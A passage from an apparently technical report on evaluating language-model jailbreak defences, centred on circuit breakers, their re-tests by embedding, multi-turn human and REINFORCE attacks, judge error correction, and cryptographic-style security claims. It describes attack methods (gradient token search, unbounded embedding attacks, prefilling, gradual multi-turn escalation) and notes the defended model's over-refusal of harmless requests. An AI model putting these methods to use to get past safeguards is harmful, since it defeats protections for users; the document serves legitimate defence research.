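| Optimised embeddings | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
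| Altered internal states | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

AutoDAN, TAP-T and PAIR are automated ways of writing jailbreaks in ordinary language. GCG uses gradients to choose a string of tokens to add to the request. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. The embedding attack resembles GCG but adjusts the embeddings directly. The last attack changes the model's internal states to suppress refusals.

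The prefilling result is the best evidence for the mechanism. Prefilling skips the point at which the model would refuse, and it succeeded on 84.9% of requests against ordinary Llama 3. Circuit breakers should still work after that point, and adding them reduced the success rate to 3.3%.

The designers also compared their method with a version of Mistral that other researchers had trained specifically against GCG. GCG succeeded against that model 7.8% of the time, compared with 11.2% for Mistral with circuit breakers, but TAP-T succeeded against it 68.7% of the time. These results support the view that training against one attack generalises poorly, and that circuit breakers generalised better to the other attacks on the list. The model trained against GCG scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 7.60 for ordinary Mistral and 7.53 for Mistral with circuit breakers.

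Gray Swan combined circuit breakers with related methods in a version of Llama 3 called Cygnet. Every attack in the table scored 0% against Cygnet except the embedding attack, which scored 7.9%. Circuit breakers also protected a model that accepts images, cutting its compliance with harmful requests from 91.0% to 14.3% when it was attacked with doctored images.

Zou and colleagues measured how often models refused 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Circuit breakers raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2%, still far below the 20.6% of Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time.

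The embedding attack row of the table should have prompted more doubt. The attack failed on about a fifth of requests against Llama 3 without circuit breakers, even though an attacker who can set embeddings to any values has enormous freedom. This suggests that the attack was weak, in which case its low success rate against circuit breakers was little evidence that the defence worked.

### The re-tests of July 2024

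On 15 July 2024, a few days after Gray Swan released its models, the forum user mikes reported a much worse effect on honest users in *Breaking Circuit Breakers*. Adding circuit breakers raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts chosen because they sound dangerous.

The two measurements are compatible. A follow-up on a sample of WildChat requests found refusal rates of 5.5% without circuit breakers and 9% with them, an increase similar to the one the designers had reported. Few WildChat requests touch on harmful subjects, so they hardly test whether a model can tell a dangerous request from one that merely sounds dangerous. Other models could make this distinction fairly well, with Claude 3 Opus refusing 9% of the OR-Bench prompts and GPT-4o refusing 1.5%.

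The model with circuit breakers seemed to refuse some harmless requests because they contained particular words. It refused to help someone who had Covid, could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". Keywords cannot be the whole explanation, since the model also detected harmful requests that contained no telltale words. But the easiest way to stop more attacks is to make a model refuse more requests of every kind, and some of the improvement in the original results may have come from that.

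The post also described attacks. Many automated attacks look for an input that makes the model begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". The forum researchers aimed for a different opening and got a harmful answer from the model fairly easily. They demonstrated this on a single request, which shows a weakness but gives little idea of how often the attack would work.

Later in July, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) re-examined the embedding attack in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. In other areas of machine learning, attacks that can change continuous inputs without limit should always succeed, so the original success rates of 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3 looked too low. Schwinn and Geisler kept the basic attack but replaced the optimiser (the rule for turning gradients into adjustments of the embeddings), started the search from different embeddings,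 and checked several outputs for each request.

The new optimiser and starting point raised the success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3. Also checking several outputs per request raised it to 100% on both. So about half of the increase came from the better search, and the rest from giving the attacker more chances.

Checking more outputs changes what the success rate measures. However, anyone who can run this attack has a copy of the model, so they can generate as many outputs as they like and keep one that works. The 100% rate is therefore closer to the risk from such an attacker than the 51.7% or 57.2%.

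Schwinn and Geisler's attack refuted the evidence that circuit breakers resist embedding attacks, and with it the hope that they would hold against an attacker with full access. They were careful not to claim more. The same attack also breaks undefended models, so the result does not show that circuit breakers are unusually weak. Nobody can use the attack on a proprietary model through a chat window. People who have the weights could run it, but retraining the model to comply would often be easier.

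Schwinn and Geisler thanked Zou and colleagues for code, weights and help. Zou and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, but the conference version of their paper kept the statement that the method works "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks".

### Attacks with ordinary text

The embedding result left open how circuit breakers would fare against someone typing into a chat window. In August 2024, Li, Han and colleagues tested this in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, using experienced human attackers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. The attackers worked on 240 HarmBench requests. Each had 30 minutes per request, with no limit on the number of turns, and up to three people could try the same request. A reviewer and then a language model had to confirm every success.

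The human attackers succeeded on 51.7% of requests against Llama 3 with circuit breakers. Six automated attacks, each limited to a single turn, together succeeded on 8.3%, even though two of them used the model's weights. A successful human attack took 13.9 minutes on average.

Li and colleagues warned against treating this as a direct comparison, because the people had more turns and sometimes more attempts. Still, the extra turns seem to have mattered, since more than 90% of the successful human attacks across the defences they tested took more than one turn. Zou and colleagues had said that they focused on single-turn conversations, so the human tests did not strictly contradict them. But most people exchange several messages with a chatbot, and a developer who relied on the published figures could easily have missed the restriction.

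Circuit breakers did best of the four defences in these tests. Human attackers succeeded 70.4% of the time against Cygnet, 75.4% against a defence that trains the model on disturbed internal states, and 87.9% against one that trains it to refuse partway through an answer. Cygnet's result is the most surprising, since every text attack in the original tests had a 0% success rate against it. Its ranking against automated attacks poorly predicted how it would do against people.

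One attacker also complained that the model was "cheating", because certain words made it produce gibberish and normal conversation became impossible. After a single gibberish answer, the attackers had to restart or go back to an earlier point. These complaints are anecdotal, but they are consistent with the model's high refusal rate on OR-Bench.

In 2025 researchers found a way to make single-turn attacks stronger too. GCG normally searches for an input $x$ that maximises $P(y_{\text{yes}} \mid x)$, the probability of a fixed compliant opening $y_{\text{yes}}$. This is a poor goal for testing circuit breakers, since a model can begin "Sure, here is" and then collapse into gibberish. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, instead maximised

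$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\big[H(y)\big],$$

the average harmfulness $H(y)$ of the answers $y$ that the model gives to $x$, as scored by a judge. The search generates answers as it goes and adjusts the input to make the more harmful ones likelier. With this change, success against Llama 3 with circuit breakers rose from 2% to 50%. Some of the outputs stuttered, which makes it harder to say how much use they would be to an attacker. Even so, the original 2.5% for GCG had depended heavily on an attack that was looking for the wrong thing.

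Multi-turn attacks appear to exploit a gap in the argument for circuit breakers. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), a Microsoft study, examined Crescendo, an automated attack that builds up to a harmful request gradually. Models often represented their answers to Crescendo as more harmless than harmful, especially later in the conversation. If a model can write harmful content while its internal states look harmless, training that reroutes recognisably harmful states will miss it. Crescendo succeeded 54.2% of the time against the circuit breaker model. By October 2025, Nasr and colleagues had reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench with a text-only attack.

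### Where the method stands in 2026

The models in these tests are small and old, but researchers still use circuit breakers as a baseline and sometimes as one layer of a larger defence. *D-Judge* (2026) reports that circuit breakers reduced the average success of five multi-turn attacks on Llama 3 from 45.6% to 17.0%. Such attacks often use a judge model to score each answer and suggest what to try next. D-Judge rewrites the answers so that the scores mislead the attacker. Combining the two defences reduced the average to 3.0%.

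This is a useful result for circuit breakers, and it shows that a defence can give real protection against weaker attacks even when the strongest attack succeeds 100% of the time. But the 3.0% may not hold if someone designs an attack against the combination.

Several newer defences also work by changing internal states. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) trained models so that their states on harmful prompts would differ from those of another model, to stop attacks developed on one model from working on the next. At most 1.1% of these transferred attacks succeeded. Embedding attacks still succeeded between 40% and 88% of the time on the two largest models, a limitation that Wertheizer and colleagues acknowledged their method shares with other defences of this type. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which broke and rebuilt another such defence, counts Schwinn and Geisler's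 100% result among those that set the standard for testing new ones.

### What a public round would have added

Gray Swan published the code and weights for circuit breakers, which was enough for outsiders to break the defence within weeks without an organised attack round. Such a round might not have found the embedding attack any sooner, but it could have made the results easier to interpret and act on.

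A round would have required a fixed claim, like the operation counts HAWK's designers stated. Zou and colleagues gave a table of results and some general statements about robustness. They called the embedding attack "an unrealistically strong threat model", but also presented it as a proxy for the worst case and counted its low success rate in the defence's favour. Supporters could therefore quote the paper to dismiss the break as irrelevant, and critics could quote it to argue that the break refuted the main claim. There would have been less to argue about if the designers had been required to state beforehand whether embedding attacks counted.

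Like NIST's teams, the designers would also have had to account for known attacks on their own work. Zou and colleagues did test against an unusually wide range of attacks, but they chose their training settings using a fixed set of attack examples, and their embedding attack targeted the usual compliant opening. If they had first had to get that attack working fully on an undefended model, they would probably have noticed that it was weak. Nasr and colleagues recommend that designers also try to break a defence by hand. Scale AI's successful attacks took about 15 minutes each, so a few days of manual testing might have revealed the multi-turn problem.

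A common record of results would have helped people deciding whether to use the defence. Measurements of the harm to honest users are hard to combine. Besides the 6.2% on WildChat and 38.5% on OR-Bench, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports an over-refusal rate of 16.5% for Llama 3 with circuit breakers, the lowest of the five defences it compares. Wertheizer and colleagues found that, with circuit breakers, 77% of answers to harmless OR-Bench prompts were garbled, a failure that many refusal tests do not count. They also found that the released model and a retrained version had different MT-Bench scores, so two papers about circuit breakers may be testing models that behave differently.

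This problem is common. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. A public round could have everyone use the same version of the model and the same way of judging it, but everyone might then miss the same problems. For example, if the organisers had measured refusals only on WildChat, they would have missed the much larger effect on OR-Bench. A round should therefore also accept results from tests that its organisers did not choose.

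Finally, the participants would have agreed in advance what should follow from a break. After HAWK's withdrawal, users still had other signature schemes. Withdrawing circuit breakers would have made less sense, because a developer may have nothing better to replace them with, and stopping some attacks is still worth 20 minutes of training. It would have been more appropriate to narrow the claim to say that circuit breakers make many single-turn text attacks harder, make the model somewhat worse for honest users, and do not withstand an attacker who can set the embeddings. But no one had the authority to require that correction, since developers of language models choose their own defences.

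## Stating the claim and deciding what counts as a break

"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" does not specify what would count as breaking the defence. Cryptographers avoid this problem by writing a security claim as a game between an attacker and an honest user, with rules that determine who wins.

### The game for signatures

Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, described the attack that signature schemes still have to resist. Written as a game, it has four steps:

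1. The signer generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses a message and receives a valid signature on it. The attacker may do this many times, and may study the earlier signatures before choosing the next message.
3. The attacker outputs a message $m^*$ and a signature $\sigma^*$.
4. The attacker wins if the verification algorithm accepts $\sigma^*$ for $m^*$ and the signer never signed $m^*$ in step 2.

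The designers claim that any attacker who can carry out at most $t$ operations and request at most $q$ signatures has a negligible chance of winning:

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m^*, \sigma^*) = \text{accept and } m^* \notin \{m_1, \dots, m_q\}\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $pk$ is the public key, $m_1, \dots, m_q$ are the messages that the signer signed, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number.

NIST required the additional signature schemes to meet this definition, according to Alagic and colleagues. The stricter definition for ML-DSA also counts a new signature on an old message as a break. Teams could claim further properties separately, such as that nobody can pass off another person's signature as their own. HAWK's team claimed its extra properties this way, so its main claim against forgery still stood after Dao refuted three of them.

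### An equivalent for a language model

A claim about a model defence needs the same parts, plus some that cryptographers can take for granted.

| Part of the claim | Signature scheme | Model defence |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A specification and parameter set | A model version, with its settings and filters |
| Successful attack | A valid signature on a new message | An output that a judge considers forbidden |
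| Access | The public key and signatures on chosen messages | The weights, or only inputs and outputs |
| Budget | Operations and signing requests | Money, time, computation and attempts |
| Tolerated success | A negligible probability | A stated share of harmful requests |
| Usefulness | Every honest signature passes verification | A stated share of harmless requests gets a useful answer |

In symbols, the developer of a model $M$ would claim that for every attacker with the stated access and budget,

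$$\Pr_{r \sim R}\big[J(r, y_r) = 1\big] \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_{h \sim H}\big[U(h, M(h)) = 1\big] \ge u.$$

The first condition covers harmful requests $r$ from a collection $R$. The attacker obtains an output $y_r$ for each request, and the judge $J$ returns 1 if the output is forbidden. The attacker may obtain forbidden outputs for at most a share $\tau$ of the requests. The second condition covers harmless requests $h$ from a collection $H$, and $U$ returns 1 if the model's answer is useful. At least a share $u$ of the answers must be useful.

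For example, Gray Swan might have claimed that its Llama 3 model with circuit breakers would answer at least 90% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, and that an attacker who has the weights, can enter only text and spends up to 30 minutes per request would succeed on at most 5% of HarmBench requests. The limits in this example are made up, but the embedding attack would have fallen outside a claim of this form, and the 38.5% refusal rate on OR-Bench would have refuted it without any attack.

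### Why the parts are hard to specify

Everyone who attacks HAWK-512 attacks the same target, but a commercial model can change without notice. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that developers often patch a model soon after someone reports an attack. This protects users, but nobody can then repeat the attack or tell whether the developer fixed the weakness or only blocked one way of exploiting it.

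Publishing the weights solves only part of this problem. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) lists several differences between software libraries that can change a test's result, such as how they split text into tokens or how coarsely they round the weights. The claim has to specify these settings too.

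An attacker's access and budget have no natural limits. Researchers who attacked image classifiers could agree to change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, which kept the picture recognisable. A similar limit makes no sense for text, because a harmful answer is unwanted whatever the input looked like. Budgets also have no obvious unit, though FAR.AI's leaderboard uses dollars.

The forbidden output is the hardest part to specify. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe a test by MLCommons, a consortium that benchmarks AI systems. They could not always reproduce the attack success rates that other researchers had published. One reason was that some studies count any answer without an explicit refusal as a success, some require a real attempt to answer, and others require an answer that serves the harmful purpose.

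An output may also break the rules without helping anyone. The MLCommons benchmark therefore gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives practical help. In most categories, a 2 on either scale counts as a violation. An answer that agrees to help with a poisoning but offers only common knowledge is a violation, and so is one that condemns poisoning but gives working instructions. Someone worried about real poisonings would care far more about the second answer, so publishing both scores is useful.

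Judging whether a model's response gives practical help takes expertise. Rando and colleagues note that ordinary people struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would produce a working one. Other researchers avoid this problem by counting any willingness to comply as harmful, even if the code the model writes would not run. Willingness is easier to judge, but counting it makes the success rate a less accurate measure of danger.

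Developers also disagree about which outputs to forbid. Some benchmarks count copying copyrighted text as a failure, but Schwinn and colleagues observe that some models were never trained to avoid it. If a benchmark combines copyright and weapons in one score, a model can score badly because of its developer's policy rather than a weak defence. A claim limited to one kind of harm is easier to interpret.

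Some successes are also trivial. An attacker can supply harmful text and ask the model to repeat it, which produces a forbidden output but gives the attacker nothing new. The signature game excludes a similar trick by not counting signatures on messages that the signer has already signed. A safety claim about a model needs a comparable exclusion, but it is harder to write because an attacker may supply part of the harmful information and get the rest from the model.

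Finally, a single forgery within the stated budget is strong evidence against a signature scheme, whereas a single harmful output is consistent with a claim that attacks on a model succeed up to 5% of the time. A forger may pick the easiest message, but if attackers on a model could pick the easiest request, the success rate would be meaningless. The organisers therefore have to choose the requests and fix the number of attempts at each.

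### How judges go wrong

Most testers use a language model as the judge because people are too slow and expensive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four such judges with 6,642 human labels on outputs from five attacks on four open models. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did little better than guessing. One judge correctly labelled 45% of Llama 3.1's answers to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

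The title somewhat exaggerates the problem. The researchers had people label only outputs that another judge had already flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The results therefore describe how judges perform on hard cases. But nearly all of a good defence's other outputs are refusals, so the hard cases largely determine its reported success rate.

Adding more judges did not solve the problem. The judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. When all the other judges misjudged an output, the remaining one usually did too.

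Some attacks benefit from a judge's false positives without anyone intending it. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request, up to 10,000 times in one study, and keeps the output that a judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, 10,000 harmless outputs will almost certainly include at least one false success. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

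The REINFORCE attack on circuit breakers uses a judge's scores to guide its search, so it may find outputs that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. This is harder to rule out with circuit breakers because the garbled text they can produce may be especially difficult to judge.

Developers can exploit the judge as well. Rando and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a developer uses the testers' judge as a filter and blocks everything it flags. The defence would then get a perfect score even if it let through harmful outputs that the judge misses. MLCommons keeps the details of its judge secret partly to prevent this kind of tuning, but outsiders then have to trust a test they cannot fully inspect.

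### A worked example

Suppose that organisers test a perfect defence on 200 requests, using a judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs. The judge will flag about 10 outputs, and the organisers will report a success rate of about 5% even though the attack never worked.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula. Let $\theta$ be the true success rate, $q_1$ the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, and $q_0$ the share of harmless outputs that it correctly passes. The expected reported rate is

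$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta).$$

Suppose that the attack really succeeds on 4 of the 200 requests, or 2%, and that the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs. On average, it flags 3.6 of the 4 harmful outputs and 9.8 of the 196 harmless ones. The reported success rate is 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the apparent successes are false.

With the same judge, a true rate of 60% would be measured as 56%, because at high rates the judge misses more successes than it wrongly counts. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of one third. Judge error therefore makes strong defences look worse than they are and weak ones look better.

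If the organisers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example this gives $0.017 / 0.85$, or 2%, which is the correct rate. In practice the error rates have to be estimated from a sample of outputs labelled by people. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless outputs in that sample, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval from 0% to about 8%. This would neither confirm nor refute a developer's claim that the success rate is at most 5%.

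A worse judge widens the interval further. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as it is for a judge that does little better than guessing.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate in the test as in the labelled sample. The MLCommons results show that this assumption can fail badly. In the labelled sample, the judge missed 16.4% of harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. At those error rates, even a perfectly safe model would have a reported rate of about 38%. Yet the benchmark's overall reported rate under attack was 18.65%, which the formula converts to an impossible true rate of minus 42%. The judge must have done much better on the test answers, perhaps because more of them were plain refusals, but these figures don't show how much better.

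### The floor on usefulness

A model that refuses every request passes any test for harmful output. Similarly, nobody could forge a signature under a scheme whose verification algorithm rejected everything. Cryptographers rule out such schemes by requiring that the algorithm accept honestly made signatures, which anyone can check by running the code.

A language model has no such exact requirement, because people use it for an open-ended range of tasks. The choice of harmless requests matters, since circuit breakers had very different refusal figures on WildChat and OR-Bench. The organisers also need to count useful answers instead of refusals, or a model that replies with gibberish will appear to have answered.

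The harmless requests should include some in the same disguises that attackers use. Maple and colleagues point out that a developer can train a model to reject anything it recognises as having the form of a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. Such a model may look safer under attack than on plain requests. Whether rejecting a form outright is acceptable depends on how many honest users write in it. It is a bigger problem for role-play, which many people ask for, than for encoded text, which few people need to send to a chatbot.

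The same version of the model has to meet both conditions. Otherwise a developer could let attackers test a strict version and give users a more helpful one.

### Remedies and their costs

The most obvious remedy is to have people check the outputs. For the MLCommons benchmark, nine reviewers independently labelled 40 answers and agreed well on whether each was unsafe, with a reliability score of 0.88. They agreed less on the two underlying scores, at 0.54 for acceptance and 0.63 for practical help. One person then labelled the rest of the 859 sampled answers, presumably because using nine reviewers for each would have cost too much.

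A public attack round could use this effort more efficiently. People would check only the successes that attackers claim, which would remove most false positives. An attacker would have good reason to appeal if the judge missed a success. This would not work for attacks that produce thousands of candidate outputs, so the rules would have to limit how many each attacker may submit.

The organisers could also drop requests that are hard to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* raised judges' average accuracy to 70% by keeping only the 41 kinds of request on which they did best. That accuracy is still poor, and a round limited in this way would tend to miss subtle harms such as propaganda.

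Another option is to count only universal jailbreaks, for example by requiring one method to work on at least 8 of 10 requests in a domain. Success is then a single event, more like a forgery, and random judge errors matter much less. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs independently, the chance of at least 8 false positives in 10 is about one in 600 million. Even at a false positive rate of 37.9%, it is below 1%. But the errors may not be independent, since an attack that fools the judge once may fool it every time. The threshold is also arbitrary, and someone who wants one dangerous answer doesn't need a universal method.

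MLCommons uses paired testing, which compares each model's answers with and without a jailbreak. The testers sent 264 harmful requests across 11 categories to eight open models, both plainly and inside known jailbreaks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under jailbreaks. The testers call this drop of 7.57 percentage points in the share of safe answers the Resilience Gap. The baseline matters because unsafe answers to plain requests are a problem that the attacks did not cause.

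Pairing also removes some judge error. If the judge's error rates are the same with and without the attack, the formula above gives

$$p_{\text{attack}} - p_{\text{plain}} = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)(\theta_{\text{attack}} - \theta_{\text{plain}}).$$

The false positives that inflate both rates cancel when the rates are subtracted, although the gap shrinks. With the judge from the worked example, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.5. However, jailbreaks often produce encoded or oddly formatted answers that are harder to judge, so the judge's error rates probably differ between the two conditions.

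Three of the eight models had a negative gap, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. This would be evidence of a good defence only if the models had recognised the jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether that had happened, or whether the models had failed to understand the disguised requests or the judge had failed to understand the answers.

Small samples also make the results less reliable. The largest gap was for violent crimes, where unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. With 24 requests and eight models, 1.56% is three answers out of 192, so a few mistakes by the judge could double the baseline or reduce it to zero. MLCommons sensibly withheld each model's results by category because it could not give adequate margins of error. But a developer's claim about weapons concerns one model and one category, so checking it requires results at that level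 of detail.

### Stand-in goals

Schwinn and colleagues propose avoiding the judge by testing attacks on goals that are harmless and easy to check. For example, a developer could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. An attack succeeds if the model outputs the key, which a simple program can verify. A 2024 contest similarly had attackers extract hidden strings. Another possible goal is to make a model use a slur, which is offensive but much easier to detect than harmful advice.

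Another advantage of the hidden key is that testers know some input releases it, so a failed attack must have missed something. With an ordinary harmful request, a failed attack may mean either that the defence is strong or that the search was poor.

This proposal is part of a broader criticism of the field. Rando and colleagues argue that a decade of work on image classifiers produced little robust protection, even though researchers agreed on the attacker's goal and limits. Research on language models lacks agreement on either, so they fear another decade of little progress. They accept that an attack on a vaguely defined target can be valuable if it exposes a real danger. But for scientific progress, they recommend formal problems that let researchers tell whether one method is better than another.

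Schwinn and colleagues add that outsiders broke more than 50 defences in the earlier field, but they doubt that this will happen again because attacks on language models take much more time and computation. The quick attacks on circuit breakers suggest that they were a little too pessimistic. Still, few defences get that much attention, and an exact test that needs little time or computation would help with the rest.

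The main objection, which Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge, is that success on a simplified goal may not predict resistance to real misuse. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes often failed when someone changed the colours or the weather. People, rather than automated searches, discovered that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense could get past most leading models. Real attackers also face filters and account monitoring, which a test on an isolated model leaves out.

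Circuit breakers raise another difficulty because they act only on harmful text. A random key is not harmful, so the circuit breakers in the released model would not protect it. The designers could train a new model to treat the key as forbidden, but attackers would then be testing the method on an artificial task. Easy extraction of the key would be a good reason to doubt the method, but even if attackers failed, the released model might still give instructions for a weapon, because harmful instructions can take many more forms than a single string.

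Stand-in goals are therefore better for testing attacks than for certifying the defence. Organisers could require an attack to recover a hidden key from an undefended model before they count its failures as evidence for the defence. To test the developer's actual claim, they would still need real harmful requests and people to check the answers.

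## Testing with gradients and continuous inputs

A failed attack is evidence for a defence only if the attacker searched well. Searching for attacks on language models differs from searching for attacks on ciphers, mainly because a failed attempt on a model often gives the attacker some idea of what to try next.

### Guessing a key and finding an input

Suppose an attacker has a message and its encryption under AES-128, and wants the key, which the owner drew at random from $2^{128}$ possibilities. The attacker can encrypt the message under a guessed key and compare the result with the encryption they have. If the guess is right, all 128 bits agree. If it is wrong, about 64 bits agree, as they would by chance, even when 127 bits of the guess are correct, so each failure rules out one key and gives no hint about the others.

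A cipher that revealed how many bits of a guessed key were correct would be useless. An attacker could flip one bit at a time, keep the flips that raised the count, and recover a 128-bit key in about 128 trials.

Attacking a language model is more like attacking this useless cipher. There is no secret input chosen in advance, and many different inputs may produce the forbidden output. An attacker with the weights can also measure progress by computing the probability that the model begins a compliant answer, which changes smoothly with the embeddings. An input that raises this probability from one in a million to one in a thousand will still usually fail, but the attacker can tell that it is an improvement.

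However, cryptanalysts usually look for structure that lets them use partial information, rather than guessing keys blindly. If AES had four rounds instead of ten, the encryptions of certain sets of 256 messages would contain a pattern that lets an attacker test each of the 16 bytes of the last round's key separately. That would take about $16 \times 256 = 4{,}096$ guesses, plus a few more to rule out false matches. Attackers on lattice schemes can even measure their progress, because they shorten the vectors of a basis step by step. The attack on HAWK used a hidden symmetry to reduce this work.

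As far as anyone knows, AES is secure because its later rounds destroy the pattern, and ML-DSA is secure because shortening a lattice basis further takes exponentially more work. Nobody designs language models to have this property. Developers train them by following gradients, which requires their outputs to respond smoothly to small changes.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a simple calculation to show why smooth responses help an attacker. Take a score that is a weighted sum of $d$ input numbers, $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, and let the attacker change each number by at most $\varepsilon$. The best attack raises every input that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowers every input that has a negative weight by $\varepsilon$. The score then rises by

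$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, d\, m,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The limit on each change stays the same as $d$ grows, but the total effect grows in proportion to $d$.

For example, one embedding in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers. If the average weight is 0.01 and the attacker may change each number by 0.05, each change moves the score by an average of 0.0005, but together they move it by about 2, which could easily turn a refusal into an answer.

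Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01, random changes would typically move the score by $0.0005 \times \sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.03, which is 64 times less than if all 4096 changes pushed the score in the same direction. This is why a model can tolerate a lot of random noise and still be easy to attack.

The gradient of this score is the list of weights, so the attacker can get all 4,096 signs from one gradient computation. Without gradients, the attacker could learn the signs in 4,096 trials by changing one number at a time. An attacker who has only three quarters of the signs right still gets half of the full effect if the weights are equal in size.

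Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same rule to image classifiers, moving every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. When they changed each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a simple classifier of handwritten digits misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable because designers keep them close to linear to make them easier to train.

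The evidence does not fully support that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are markedly less linear along the straight line from an image towards its altered version than in random directions. The calculation therefore shows how tiny changes can add up, but does not predict how far a real model's score will move. In practice, attackers take many small steps and compute a new gradient after each one.

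### Attacks on embeddings

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, applied this approach to language models. Their attacker leaves the weights alone and adds $n$ extra embeddings $e$ after a harmful request $x$. If each embedding has $D$ numbers, the attacker tries to solve

$$\min_{e \,\in\, \mathbb{R}^{n \times D}} L(e), \qquad L(e) = -\log p(y^* \mid x, e),$$

where $y^*$ is a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is a guide". Each step applies the rule

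$$e \leftarrow e - \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_e L(e)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. There is no limit on how far the embeddings may move. With 20 embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, the attacker adjusts 81,920 numbers at once.

The opening $y^*$ contains none of the harmful details, so any that follow must come from the model. An attacker with so much freedom could otherwise supply the answer. The researchers also measured output quality, since embeddings that correspond to no text might easily produce nonsense.

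Researchers expect an attack of this kind to succeed if it can change the input without limit. Against an image classifier, for example, an attacker who can change every pixel freely can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Carlini and colleagues concluded that an unlimited attack should eventually reach 100% success, and that one that doesn't is probably faulty.

The argument for language models is nearly as strong. The attacker can choose the embeddings of any text of a given length, so the best embedding attack must do at least as well as the best text attack of that length. The attacker can also use embeddings that match no real token, and needs to control only the first few words of the answer. But no theorem guarantees success. The attack would fail against a model that had never learned the harmful information, or one that gave the same refusal to every input. Testers should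 rule out both explanations before they attribute a failure to the attack.

Results so far have matched the expectation. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, the attack succeeded on every request against five models, including the two with circuit breakers. The researchers allowed 2,000 steps for those two models and 200 for the others, so circuit breakers may have slowed the search without stopping it.

### From embeddings back to text

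An attacker who finds embeddings that work has to turn them into text to use them in a chat window. The obvious way is to replace each embedding with the nearest real token, but this usually ruins the attack. The real tokens are a few tens of thousands of points scattered through a space of 4,096 dimensions, and an attack that uses points between them may stop working when each point is moved to the nearest token.

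Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared several ways around this problem in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. In one test, the attacker had to make a model output an exact harmful sentence. Two methods that searched among continuous values before choosing tokens failed on all 100 sentences with both Vicuna, which had weak safety training, and Llama 2. Their own method, GCG, succeeded on 88% of the sentences with Vicuna and 57% with Llama 2.

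GCG works on tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to decide which replacements to test. Suppose the token at position $i$ has embedding $E_{\text{old}}$, and the attacker is considering a token with embedding $E_{\text{new}}$. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss $L$ at that position, the loss after the swap is roughly

$$L_{\text{new}} \approx L_{\text{old}} + (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}) \cdot g_i.$$

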